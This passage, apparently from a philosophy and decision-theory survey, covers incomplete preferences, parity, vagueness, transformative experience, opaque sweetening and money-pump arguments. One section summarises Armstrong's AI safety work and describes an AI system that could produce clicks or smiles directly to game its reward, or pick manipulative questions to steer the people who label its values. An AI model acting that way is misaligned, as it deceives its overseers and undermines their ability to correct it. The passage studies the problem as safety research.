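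These experiments changed how much people valued something, but not whether they thought it good or bad. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) tested whether people have a settled view of which it is. Ariely told 146 students he would give a 15-minute reading of Walt Whitman's poetry. Half first considered whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if he paid them $2. All then learned that the reading was free. Of those who had thought about paying, 35 percent wanted to attend, compared with 8 percent of those who had thought about being paid.

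A student might have taken the first question as a hint about the quality of the reading. So in a further experiment, the students first heard a minute of the poetry and could see that the last digit of their own social security number decided which question they answered. Still, 49 percent of one group were willing to attend for free, compared with 9 percent of the other. In a separate test, students who had considered paying offered more money for longer readings, and those who had considered being paid demanded more for longer ones. In terms of the running example, they knew that a larger z would matter more but had not settled whether k was positive or negative.

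The poetry experiments come closest to the case of an unfamiliar feature, but they involved a few hundred students, one rather odd event and mostly hypothetical questions. There is more evidence on prices, but it is more mixed. The economists Maniadis, Tufano and List reported that they could not reproduce the result of one of the original experiments. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. A later experiment with a large sample, in which people considered selling a bottle of wine for a random price, found no effect.

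Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of how an initial number affects the prices people state. They found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early experiments. Offering real money for the answers made no discernible difference. Explicitly random numbers had less influence than numbers that might carry information, so some of the effect may come from people treating the initial number as a clue. The results suggest that people often have only a rough range in mind for what a good is worth to them, and that the first question can affect where in that range they settle.

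The same problem arises in surveys that put a price on environmental goods. These surveys typically ask people whether they would vote for a programme, such as protecting a coastline from oil spills, if it cost their household a stated amount. Ariely and colleagues cite two earlier studies of public goods in which a higher amount in the first question led people to state a higher value afterwards. In 1993, a panel of economists advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended that such surveys let people decline to vote and ask those who do so why. Someone who says they "would not vote" may be roughly indifferent between the two votes, or unable to decide without more time or information, but a survey that offers only "for" and "against" records a vote in either case.

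### Features that nobody has thought of

Surveys of this kind at least describe the feature. The villager of 1700 had never heard of a genome and so could not even be unsure about genetic privacy. Economists call this unawareness. Someone who is unsure about k can assign probabilities to its possible values, but an unaware person cannot, because they have never thought of k. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, notes that people may or may not realize that there are outcomes they have not thought of. A careful villager might have expected the future to bring surprises without knowing what any of them would be.

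In Karni and Vierø's theory of growing awareness, a person who discovers a new possible outcome keeps the relative probabilities of the events they had already considered. If they thought rain was twice as likely as snow, they still do after learning that hail is possible. The theory has no similar rule for how much they should value the new outcome, because their old preferences did not cover it.

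In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish changing a preference from adding one. If preferences can be incomplete, someone who forms a view where they had none gains a preference without giving up an old one. In that case, a villager who learned about genomes and came to want them kept private would have formed a new preference rather than discovered one they already had.

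Sometimes, though, an existing value does cover the new case. Suppose the villager hated neighbours reading their letters and would feel the same way about people reading their genome, however an interviewer explained genomes. Then the villager already cared about privacy and only lacked the facts about genomes. But suppose the villager would welcome genetic testing after hearing about inherited diseases and reject it after hearing about insurers, and further reflection would not reconcile the two reactions. Then the villager's existing values do not determine an answer. An interviewer who explains the feature only once cannot tell these cases apart.

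### Experiences that people cannot evaluate in advance

Even a good explanation may not be enough for someone to form a view. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences are transformative. As Villiger explains the argument, part of the value of an outcome is what it is like to live through it, and people can usually learn what an unfamiliar kind of experience is like only by having it. Someone without children can read every study of parenthood and still not know what being a parent would be like for them, so they cannot calculate the expected value of having a child or use standard decision theory to decide whether to have one.

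Experience can also change what a person cares about. Someone who enjoys parties may prefer an evening at home after becoming a parent. Decision theory does not settle how much weight the person should give to their present preferences relative to those they would later have.

A common reply is that people can ask those who have already had the experience. Villiger points out that such reports are hard to use for predicting a numerical utility. If one parent puts the utility of parenthood at 80, other people cannot interpret the number unless they can match at least two points on the parent's scale with points on their own, and there seems to be no way to do this. Rating an outcome in words, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", is less demanding.

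If a feature z has always been 0 and a machine can set it to 10, nobody has lived with z at 10, so there is nobody to ask what it is like. A risk-neutral person who is unsure of k, but expects it to be 0 on average, would prefer to learn more before choosing. If they can learn only by living with the change, they will choose as if they were indifferent, although they may regret their choice afterwards.

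### Parity

Sartre's student understood both of his options and had thought about them, but still could not rank them. Philosophers usually discuss which option is better in such cases, rather than which one a person prefers, and they disagree about what makes ranking impossible. Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022) surveys the main positions.

Ruth Chang argues that two things can be on a par, a fourth possibility besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". Options on a par differ by an amount that matters, so they are not equal, but the difference does not favour either of them.

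Chang's argument for parity begins with a novelist and a poet. Neither is better than the other, and they are not equally good. Chang then considers a series of novelists, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, ending with one so bad that the poet is clearly better. The poet is therefore comparable with that last novelist. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot turn two comparable things into incomparable ones. If so, every earlier novelist in the series is comparable with the poet too, including the first. Since none of the three usual relations holds between the first novelist and the poet, Chang concludes that a fourth one does, which she calls parity.

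Critics doubt Chang's principle that a small change cannot end comparability, which supports the step from one novelist to the next. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does, and the principle may be wrong for the same reason. In the running example, the person with the set of utility functions prefers A to (0, 10), but raising ordinary welfare in the second state from 0 to 0.1 creates a gap in that person's preferences. Someone who models gaps in this way can reject Chang's principle, although Chang could answer that the two states are then on a par.

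Chang does not think people have to choose at random between options on a par. In Villiger's example, a student torn between medicine and philosophy may commit to being a person who takes responsibility for the well-being of others, which gives them a new reason to become a doctor. They may also drift into one career without committing to it. Villiger's definition of parity requires that a person can assess the value of both options. Parity therefore fits the student much better than the villager, who could not assess a genome law at all.

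### Vagueness

In Andersson and Herlitz's volume, John Broome argues that these are cases of vagueness, like whether an orange shade counts as red. He relies on supervaluation, a theory in which a vague word can be made precise in many ways, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. If staying is better than leaving on some sharpenings of "better" and worse on others, neither is definitely better.

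Each utility function in the set for z can serve as a sharpening. On this reading, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that B+ is better than A. But every function ranks the two states, so it is definitely true that one is better or that they are equal. Broome's view therefore keeps completeness in a sense, even though nobody can say which state is better.

In one of his arguments, the student compares staying with various ways of leaving, some safer than others. As the journey gets safer, leaving seems to come closer to being better than staying, even while neither is definitely better. Vagueness explains this, because there are more sharpenings on which a safer journey is better than staying. If each journey were definitely neither better than, worse than, nor equal to staying, they would all seem to stand in the same relation to it.

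Broome once argued, more ambitiously, that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y must definitely be better. If so, parity and incomparability could not exist alongside vagueness. Luke Elson found a counterexample, which Broome now accepts. Elson prefers any large country to any country that is not large as a holiday destination, and has no other preferences about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, while it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. By Broome's principle, France is definitely better and so definitely large. But the same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome regards the example as contrived and thinks the principle may still hold in ordinary cases.

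Chang objects that people can settle vague questions by stipulation. If it is unclear whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and nothing remains to find out. But stipulating that a career in investment banking is better than one in interior design does not settle how the careers compare.

The objection has some force for the student's choice but less for z, at least where nobody's attitudes yet determine an answer, because there may be nothing further to discover. But people would hardly accept a decree as an answer about z either, if they later had to live with the consequences.

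### Several permissible rankings

In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) start from the preferences it is fitting to have. One thing is better than another if every permissible ranking places it higher, and the two are equally good if every permissible ranking ties them. If the permissible rankings disagree, the two things are incommensurable. The set of permissible rankings has the same structure as the set of utility functions, but it contains the rankings a person may reasonably adopt, whether or not they have adopted any.

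Permissible rankings can disagree slightly or severely, so Hájek and Rabinowicz also define degrees of disagreement. It is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, but somewhat easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still over Schumann, and easy over Salieri. If nearly all permissible rankings place one thing above another, the first is "almost better" than the second.

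In the running example, if we give equal weight to equal ranges of k, the share of functions that rank (h, 10) above A is h/20. That is 50.5 percent for B+, 75 percent for (15, 10) and 95 percent for (19, 10). A person has a gap in all three cases, but the last state is almost better than A. However, a different weighting would give different shares, so the percentages are only as justified as the weighting. With an unfamiliar feature, there may be few reasons to choose one weighting over another.

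Hájek and Rabinowicz apply the idea to a puzzle from Derek Parfit, in which a population of people with excellent lives is replaced by a much larger one whose lives are slightly less good, and the replacement is then repeated many times. If each step is an improvement, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than the first population, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. They reply that some of the steps are only almost improvements. A series of such steps need not produce an improvement overall, because the rankings on which a step is not an improvement can differ from step to step. If each of 20 steps fails to be an improvement on 5 percent of the rankings, and these groups do not overlap, then every ranking includes a step that is not an improvement, and possibly none of them places the last population above the first.

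Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the proposal a step forward but object that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only "at great cost". Broome makes a more basic objection to Rabinowicz's approach. It requires that permissible rankings never be circular, but Rabinowicz cannot derive this from the fact that "better than" is never circular, because he defines "better" in terms of permissible rankings. Rabinowicz can answer that to prefer one thing to another is to favour it more, and "more" cannot be circular. Broome replies that this does not explain why a person is not allowed to change their mind between choices.

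With unfamiliar features, it is also hard to decide which rankings are permissible. People comparing Einstein and Bach can draw on long experience of arguing about science and music. Nobody has that experience with z, so any limits on k are a guess, and different limits could close the gap between A and B+.

### When a familiar concept comes apart

A feature can also become unfamiliar because a concept people have always used stops working. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this splintering. His example is happiness. Happy people tend to smile, say they are happy and have certain levels of serotonin and dopamine in the brain. They are also living beings with memories and a continuing identity, although people don't usually mention this. "Happiness" is a convenient name for the combination because these features normally occur together.

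Some of the features that usually accompany happiness can already occur without the others. Few people would hesitate to say that a person with paralysed facial muscles can be happy without smiling. It is less clear whether someone who cannot form new memories can be truly happy. A simple program that prints "I am happy" forever has one of these features and almost none of the others. People could extend the word "happy" to cover the program or invent a new word.

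If people only want to describe the world, whether to call a program happy is a question of which usage is more convenient. But people also want happiness and try to bring it about. If they decide the program is happy, filling computers with copies of it could look worthwhile, whereas if they decide it isn't, nobody has to care how many copies exist. Their existing preference for more happiness doesn't settle the question, because it formed in a world where the question never came up.

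Armstrong describes how this could happen to an AI system that learns to make people happy. After each conversation, the person clicks "happy" or "disappointed", and the system receives a reward of 1 or 0. It later learns that people who click "happy" nearly always smile too. The data then fit a reward for clicks and a reward for smiles almost equally well. The two rewards differ when a smiling person leaves without clicking, or when a bored one clicks at random. They could differ much more if the system found ways to produce clicks or smiles directly.

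He proposes a way to detect the problem. The system keeps every reward function that fits its data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit closely. For each function, it calculates the highest value it could achieve by pursuing that function alone, then takes the weighted average of these values. It also calculates the highest value it could achieve by pursuing a weighted mixture of all the functions. The first figure is never lower than the second, and the difference between them measures how much the functions conflict.

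In the running example, suppose that z has always been 0, so that h + z and h − z fit the data equally well, and give each a weight of one half. Their mixture is h. While the system can reach only A = (10, 0), both functions and the mixture have a maximum of 10, so the difference between the average maximum and the mixture's maximum is zero. Once the system can also reach B = (10, 10), the maximum is 20 for h + z and 10 for h − z, an average of 15. The maximum of h is still 10, so the difference is now 5. It became positive because z can now vary, although no one's views changed.

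Armstrong's first response is to make the system conservative, for example by having it judge each state mainly by the reward function that gives it the lowest value. A strict version of this rule would value A at 10 and B+ at 0.1, the lower of 20.1 and 0.1. The system would stay at A, whereas a system that averaged the two functions would move to B+ for the extra 0.1 of welfare. The rule protects against the change only if the system's candidates include a reward function that counts against it. If h were the only candidate, the system would detect no conflict.

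The other response is to ask people, choosing the questions that best separate the candidate functions. Armstrong also sees a problem with this, because a capable system may be able to predict the answer to each question and could then choose its own reward by choosing what to ask. He suggests training it on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but expects that a sufficiently capable system would eventually be able to influence those labels as well. It would then have to extrapolate from what it had already learned, with extra caution. The poetry experiments suggest that it may not take much skill to steer people who have no settled view. Asking students whether they would pay or expect to be paid changed how many of them wanted to attend.

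## Rules for a single choice between incomparable options

People sometimes have to choose before they have settled how their options compare. In standard decision theory, a person should choose an option that they rank at least as high as every other. If A and B are incomparable and are the only options, neither meets this requirement. Decision theorists have therefore worked out how much of the standard theory still holds when preferences are incomplete, and have proposed rules for choosing in such cases.

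### Utility theory without completeness

The running example assumed that a set of utility functions, one for every k from −1 to 1, describes a person with no settled view of z. Representation theorems show when such a set must exist. They prove that any preferences meeting certain general conditions, called axioms, match a utility function or a set of them. The preferences here are between lotteries, which assign a known probability to each possible outcome.

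Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory has four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Under independence, a person who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water, and likewise for any other odds and any third drink. Because of independence, the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Continuity rules out prizes so good that even the tiniest chance of one outweighs everything else. Without it, ordinary numbers could not measure utility.

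In 1962, Aumann developed a parallel theory that does without completeness. Its axioms still guarantee a utility function, but only the one-way kind, which respects all the person's preferences and adds others. Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that anyone who maximizes such a function will never choose an option when they prefer another available one. But the function does not show which other choices would have been just as acceptable. For example, maximizing ordinary welfare h does not show that the person could equally well have stayed at A.

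Two years later, Aumann corrected one of the theorems, which was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the ranking, as the functions for k = −1 and k = 1 do in the running example. It also holds under a stronger continuity axiom.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's 2004 theorem shows that if a person's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, a set of utility functions reproduces the whole ranking exactly. If the preferences are also complete, all the functions rank the options the same way, so one is enough.

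The ranking at the edge of a gap depends on the form of the continuity axiom. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok assume that a ranking that holds up to a limit also holds at the limit. The person in the running example ranks (h, 10) at least as high as A whenever h is above 20, so they must also rank (20, 10) at least as high as A. Evren assumes instead that a strict preference survives any small enough change. The person then cannot prefer (20, 10) to A, because they do not prefer (19.99, 10) to A. This gives Karni and Vierø's stricter rule.

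### Three rules

Maximality, the rule used in the earlier choice between careers, allows a person to choose any option unless they prefer another available option to it. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield find it very plausible that a rational person must follow this rule when choosing between sure outcomes.

Another rule allows a person to choose an option only if at least one function in the set ranks it highest. I. J. Good and Isaac Levi proposed versions of it.

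Under Truman Bewley's 1986 inertia rule, a person leaves the status quo only for an option they prefer to it. Bewley was concerned with people who are unsure of probabilities, but the rule applies equally well to people who have not settled what they value.

The next table applies the three rules to A = (10, 0), B = (10, 10) and B+ = (10.1, 10). In the column for the inertia rule, A is the status quo.

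| Menu | Indifferent to z | Gap: maximality | Gap: best under some function | Gap: inertia from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B | A or B | A |
| A, B+ | B+ | A or B+ | A or B+ | A |
| A, B, B+ | B+ | A or B+ | A or B+ | A |

Under maximality, a gap between A and B permits either choice, just as a tie does. But an indifferent person must switch for a small gain, while someone with a gap may decline the extra 0.1 of welfare and stay at A.

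They may also accept the move from A to B+. Maximality permits it, and so does the rule that requires an option to be best under some function, since every k above −0.01 favours B+. Only the inertia rule forbids the move, because the world starts at A. If the world started at B+, the rule would forbid going back to A, so two people with the same preferences may have to act differently because they started in different places. Economists have used gaps in preferences to explain why people often stick with what they have. A machine that followed the inertia rule would leave z alone for as long as people had no view of it.

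Maximality and the best-under-some-function rule give different answers when the menu includes a compromise. Let C be the state (9, 5), whose value is 9 + 5k. It has a little less welfare than A or B, and z is in the middle of its scale. A person with a gap prefers neither A nor B to C, because C is better than A if k is above 0.2 and better than B if k is below −0.2. Maximality therefore allows them to choose C from the three. But no value of k is both above 0.2 and below −0.2, so every function ranks either A or B above C, and the best-under-some-function rule excludes C.

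Lederman objects to this feature of Levi's rule in *Of marbles and matchsticks*. If a person may choose C over A and may choose C over B, it is hard to see why they may not choose C when A and B are both available. A defender can answer that whatever view of z the person eventually formed, C would not have been the best choice. But C is never more than 6 units below the best option, while A and B can each be 10 units below it, so someone who wants to limit how wrong they could be has a reason to choose C.

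Evren shows that, under the stricter continuity axiom, the two rules permit exactly the same choices if the menu also includes every lottery over its options. A fair coin toss between A and B is worth 10 + 5k, which is 1 more than C for every k, so maximality also rules out C once the toss is available. But the toss can only give the person A or B, and they prefer neither to C. Whether they should still prefer the toss is one of the main disputes about choice under uncertainty.

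### Two boxes and a coin

Caspar Hare introduced a related puzzle, called opaque sweetening, in 2010. Applied to the running example, the puzzle is as follows. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two boxes gets A and which gets B, then adds 0.1 of welfare to the first box. The chooser knows all of this but cannot see the coin or look inside the boxes.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
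|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | (10.1, 0) | (10.1, 10) | 10.1 + 5k |
| Plain box | (10, 10) | (10, 0) | 10 + 5k |

The sweetened box is worth 0.1 more for every k, so all the functions favour it. But the person is choosing between (10.1, 0) and B if the coin landed heads, and between B+ and A if it landed tails. Both pairs are incomparable, so the person can be certain that they would have no preference between the contents if they opened both boxes. The puzzle is whether they must take the sweetened box.

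One argument that the person must prefer the sweetened box relies on a hypothetical third box, which holds A on heads and B on tails, with no added welfare. The sweetened box is better than the third box however the coin lands. The third box and the plain box each give an even chance of A or B, so the person should be indifferent between them. They should therefore prefer the sweetened box to the plain one.

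Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, presents the puzzle as an impossibility result. If people may have gaps that survive small improvements, these four principles cannot all be true:

1. If two gambles offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, a person must be indifferent between them.
2. If one gamble gives a preferred prize however things turn out, a person must prefer that gamble.
3. If a person prefers x to y and is indifferent between y and z, they must prefer x to z.
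4. If the prize from one gamble is never worse than the prize from another, however things turn out, a person need not prefer the other gamble.

Together, the first three principles require a preference for the sweetened box, while the fourth implies that the person may lack one. Most of the debate is between philosophers who reject the first principle and those who reject the fourth.

### Whether the person must take the extra welfare

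Hare cautiously gives up the fourth principle. In Hare's theory, prospectism, a person may choose an option only if it has the highest expected utility under some way of completing their preferences. This extends the best-under-some-function rule to gambles and excludes the plain box. Hare also argues, more simply, that the extra welfare counts in favour of the sweetened box, and the person knows of nothing that counts in favour of the plain one.

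Bales and colleagues keep a version of the fourth principle, which they call Competitiveness. It permits any action whose result, in every state of the world, is no worse than the result of any alternative. They give up Hare's assumption that what a person may choose depends only on the possible prizes and their probabilities.

Hare supports that assumption with a one-box case. A coin toss determines whether the box contains A or B, and the person can have the box alone or the box with an extra 0.1. Obviously they should take the extra 0.1, and the prizes and probabilities are the same as in the two-box case. Bales and colleagues reply that the one-box choice is obvious only because the extra 0.1 gives a better result whichever prize is in the box, so it would be just as obvious if the chance of A were one in six.

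In the two-box choice, by contrast, the requirement to take the sweetened box holds only when the odds are almost exactly even. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. The sweetened box is then worth 10.1 + 4k and the plain box 10 + 6k, so the plain box is better for every k above 0.05, and prospectism permits either. In this example, the requirement disappears once the probability of heads is above 50.5 percent or below 49.5 percent. Someone on Hare's side can accept this, because with uneven odds the boxes differ in how much z they are likely to contain, so the person's unsettled view of z matters again.

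Bales and colleagues also challenge Hare's simpler reason, using the case of a person who has lost everything in a fire. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right-hand box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left-hand box, and the charity also adds a suit to each box. The person would much rather have a suit and the casual voucher than anything else, so they should take the left-hand box. But if we list their reasons separately, both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and the same chance of a suit, so the right-hand box looks better because it also has the dollar. Bales and colleagues conclude that reasons must attach to whole outcomes. The example works because a suit is worth much more with the casual voucher than with the suit shop voucher.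 Welfare and z do not interact in this way in the running example, so the objection has less force there.

Schoenfield's *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (2014) gives a different argument for the same permission. Suppose you want to donate cash to either a free meals programme or an arts programme, and the two donations are on a par. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but you have forgotten which is which. If you drive east, you could give a lift to a man walking that way with a heavy suitcase. Driving east has a higher expected value on every way of valuing the outcomes. Yet you know it will not lead to a better outcome than driving west, because a lift is too small a benefit to break the parity between the donations.

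Schoenfield holds that expected value matters only as a guide to value. On this view, if a person is certain that neither option will bring about more value than the other, it is an "expected-value fetish" to require one of them anyway. Schoenfield therefore rejects the principle that a person ought to choose whichever option every function in the set ranks highest. Many people feel that you should help the traveller, but Schoenfield suggests that driving west might show bad character without being impermissible.

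The permissive view is hard to turn into a full theory. Schoenfield knows of only one decision theory that fits it, which Hare described and then rejected. That theory lets a person use a different utility function for each way a coin could land. Lederman shows that it would allow someone who likes marbles and matchsticks to refuse a coin toss that wins 100 matchsticks or loses one. The person can evaluate the gain with a function that gives matchsticks hardly any weight and the loss with one that gives them a great deal. Refusing would be strange for someone who values each extra matchstick equally and does not mind risk, since the choice involves only matchsticks and incomparability has nothing to do with it.

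### Arguments for counting only prizes and probabilities

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that a person must take the sweetened box. They rely on Stochastic Dominance, which requires a person to prefer one gamble to another if, for every prize x, it gives at least as high a chance of a prize at least as good as x, and for some x it gives a higher chance. They give up the fourth principle on Doody's list.

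They first answer the argument that a person may defer to their better-informed self, who would have no preference after opening the boxes. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you get a prize or a slightly better version of it, and you can choose whether heads or tails gives you the better one. You know you will prefer one of these choices once you learn how the coin landed, but you should be indifferent now. So you should not always share your informed self's attitudes, and a defender of deference has to explain why you should share that self's lack of preference about the boxes when you should not share its lack of indifference about the coin.

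Francis and Gustafsson also agree with Schoenfield that choices between gambles should serve what people care about in the outcomes, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose a person cannot rank being a lawyer and being a poet, and faces a version of the two boxes in which the sweetened one adds $1 to the salary. Fulfilment favours one box on heads and the other equally strongly on tails, so it cancels out, while money favours the sweetened box overall. In the running example, each box has an even chance of containing z at 10, and only welfare distinguishes them.

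Someone who gives up the first principle on Doody's list will deny that considerations cancel across different ways the coin could land. Francis and Gustafsson therefore argue for this cancelling in steps, using choices that involve no incomparability. Suppose a person cannot rank an apple and an orange but prefers either to poison. If a fair coin decides between an apple and poison, the person should not care which side brings the apple, and the same goes for an orange and poison. The next step uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

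| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| G2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| G3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| G4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each row differs from the one above only by a swap of poison and a fruit. By the Sure-Thing Principle, a person can ignore any state in which two gambles give the same prize, so they should be indifferent between each row and the next, and by transitivity between G1 and G4. Both of these give poison in state 3, so by the Sure-Thing Principle again, the person should be indifferent between getting an apple in state 1 with an orange in state 2 and the reverse. That is the disputed claim about the plain box and the third box, and the rest of the argument for the sweetened box then follows.

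To resist the argument, a defender of the plain box must reject transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle or the claim about fruit and poison. Rejecting the last would mean giving up ordinary reasoning about probabilities even where people can rank all the prizes. Francis and Gustafsson do not assume that gaps in preferences are rational, and if they are not, the puzzle does not arise.

Doody reaches a similar conclusion through a second impossibility result, which avoids the two contested principles. Suppose you cannot rank a ski holiday and a beach holiday, and a fair coin has placed one in each of two boxes. One box, called the sweetened box, also contains $20. You can pay $2.50 for the sweetened box or roll a die. If the die lands on 1, you get the plain box; otherwise, you get the sweetened box free. Rolling never gives you a worse result, and five times out of six it gives you the same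 holiday and $2.50 more. So it seems you are at least allowed to roll.

But paying gives you $17.50 for certain, while rolling gives you $16.67 on average, and each holiday is equally likely either way. If each extra dollar is worth the same to you whichever holiday you get, every utility function favours paying. Doody reaches the same verdict from dominance, transitivity and a principle for balancing gains against losses that applies only when the two options' results are comparable in every state. Anyone who evaluates gambles by prizes and probabilities must therefore explain why it is wrong to choose the option that is never worse and probably better. Anyone who says you may roll has to give up one of the other principles. Doody thinks transitivity is the best one to give up, despite the risk of accepting trades that lose money.

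### Preferring a gamble to its prizes

Under Lederman's Negative Dominance principle, a person who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one of the first gamble's prizes to at least one of the second's. The principle therefore forbids preferring the coin toss between A and B to C, since the person prefers neither A nor B to C. It does not rule out preferring the sweetened box in the two-box case, because one of that box's possible prizes, B+, is better than B, a possible prize in the plain box.

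In Lederman's example, Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She will not trade two marbles for four matchsticks or two matchsticks for four marbles, but she doesn't prefer her present collection to what either trade would give her. Someone offers her a coin toss to decide which of these trades she makes. On average she gains one marble and one matchstick, so it looks like a good offer, but the toss can only give her a trade she does not prefer to keeping what she has.

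Lederman shows that Mira must prefer the coin toss if she satisfies independence, values each extra marble and each extra matchstick equally, and is neither attracted to risk nor averse to it. The argument has four steps, in which each pair gives the change in matchsticks first and in marbles second:

1. An even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks is worth nothing to Mira, and so is an even chance of winning or losing four marbles. By independence, a fair four-sided die that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4) is also worth nothing.
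2. Improve two of the results by adding four marbles to (−4, 0) and four matchsticks to (0, −4). Mira must now prefer the die roll to what she has.
3. The results (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of each is worth the same to her as (−2, 4). In the same way, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is worth the same as (4, −2).
4. By independence, the improved die roll is worth the same as an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which is the coin toss. So she must prefer the coin toss to what she has.

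Every set of utility functions that values lotteries by expected utility satisfies independence, so the standard model of gaps conflicts with Negative Dominance. Lederman (2023) proves in a companion paper, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, that the conflict remains if a large enough gain in one good can make up for a loss in the other, and also if the person's interest in each good declines as they get more of it.

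Lederman agrees with Francis and Gustafsson that a person must take the sweetened box, but is reluctant to give up Negative Dominance. Mira has no taste for gambling as such, so if she prefers none of the prizes to what she has, nothing seems to explain her preference for the coin toss. Lederman therefore develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and Stochastic Dominance and gives up independence. In this theory, a person values a gamble at its average only when they can rank all its prizes against each other. Lederman proves that the theory is consistent but does not fully endorse it.

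Supporters of independence may be able to explain Mira's preference if gaps come from vagueness, as Broome argues. The coin toss could be definitely better than what she has, even though neither prize is definitely better. Lederman considers this the most promising explanation, but notes that it won't help people who think some options really are incomparable.

Francis and Gustafsson give up Negative Dominance. In their example, a person chooses between a job package of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday and a coin toss between two others, one with $100,000 and 55 days and the other with $200,000 and 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so a person who values each extra dollar as much as the last, and likewise each extra day of holiday, would presumably prefer the fixed offer, even if they could not rank it against either of the other packages. In their view, the person cares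 about money and holiday, and Negative Dominance misses this because it concerns only how whole packages rank against each other.

The example is persuasive because everyone knows that more money and more holiday are good, and has some idea of how each extra day compares with the last. People have no such knowledge of an unfamiliar feature. The coin toss between A and B beats C under every function only because all the functions have the form h + kz, so that a rise of 5 in z and a fall of 5 cancel out. Someone who has never thought about z has no more reason to accept that form than to accept any particular k. They might come to think that z is best in the middle of its scale. If the set includes the function h − |z − 5|, then under that function C is worth 9 and the coin toss is worth 5, because A and B are each worth 5, so the person no longer prefers the toss.

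The argument for the sweetened box does not depend on any such assumption. The two boxes have the same chance of containing each level of z, and the sweetened one has 0.1 more welfare, so every function that treats more welfare as better ranks it higher, whatever the function's shape. But this result covers only choices in which both options are equally likely to lead to each level of z. When someone must choose between leaving z unchanged and changing it for a small gain in welfare, the functions disagree, and maximality permits either choice.

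## Gaps over a series of choices

Maximality applies to one choice at a time, so a person with a gap who uses it at every step can end up with something clearly worse than what they started with. Suppose they start at A = (10, 0), with welfare at 10 and the unfamiliar feature z at 0, and someone offers them B = (10, 10). They have no preference between the two, so they may accept. The person then offers them A− = (9.9, 0). They have no preference between B and A− either, since B is better if k is above −0.01 and worse if k is below it. If they accept again, z returns to 0 and they have lost 0.1 of welfare. Maximality permits every step, so they could accept a hundred rounds of such offers and bring their welfare down to zero.

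The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for cases like this, in which each choice seems fine but the series serves the person badly. An indifferent person does not have this problem. They might move from A to B, but they would refuse the second offer because they prefer B to A−.

The person's choices seem to form a cycle, even though their preferences do not. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that consumers whose preferences are transitive but incomplete may choose in cycles when they are forced to choose.

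### The money-pump argument for completeness

A money pump is a series of trades in which a person pays for something they could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a job candidate in 1955 whose preferences are circular. The candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the candidate has the original offer again and $60 less. Gustafsson adds that a money pump counts against someone's preferences only if they know all the offers in advance, because a rational person can still lose money to someone who knows more.

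The candidate prefers each new contract to the last. The person who goes from A to B to A− could instead stop at B without acting against any preference, so an exploiter could not rely on profiting from this person. To show that gaps are irrational, Gustafsson looks for a series of offers in which a person with a gap has to lose.

According to the argument, trading A for B and then B for A− is irrational, so at least one of the two trades must be irrational. It must be the first, because by the second trade A is no longer available and the person does not prefer B to A−. Whether giving up A was rational cannot depend on what the person does later, so it was a mistake even if they would have stopped at B. More generally, a person should not take a step that could lead to something worse than they can have now and could not lead to anything better.

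This caution protects the person from the two trades but exposes them to a different series of offers. Suppose they start with A and know that they will get the following four offers one at a time. The series ends when they accept one, and if they refuse all four, they keep A.

| Offer | State if they accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | (9.9, 0) |
| 2 | (9.8, 0) |
| 3 | (10, 10) |
| 4 | (9.9, 10) |

The person works backwards from the last offer:

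- At offer 4, they have no preference between (9.9, 10) and (10, 0), so they might accept or refuse.
- At offer 3, refusing could therefore leave them with (9.9, 10), which is worse than (10, 10), and could not get them anything they prefer to (10, 10). Caution tells them to accept.
- At offer 2, they are in effect choosing between (9.8, 0) and (10, 10). They cannot compare these, so they might do either.
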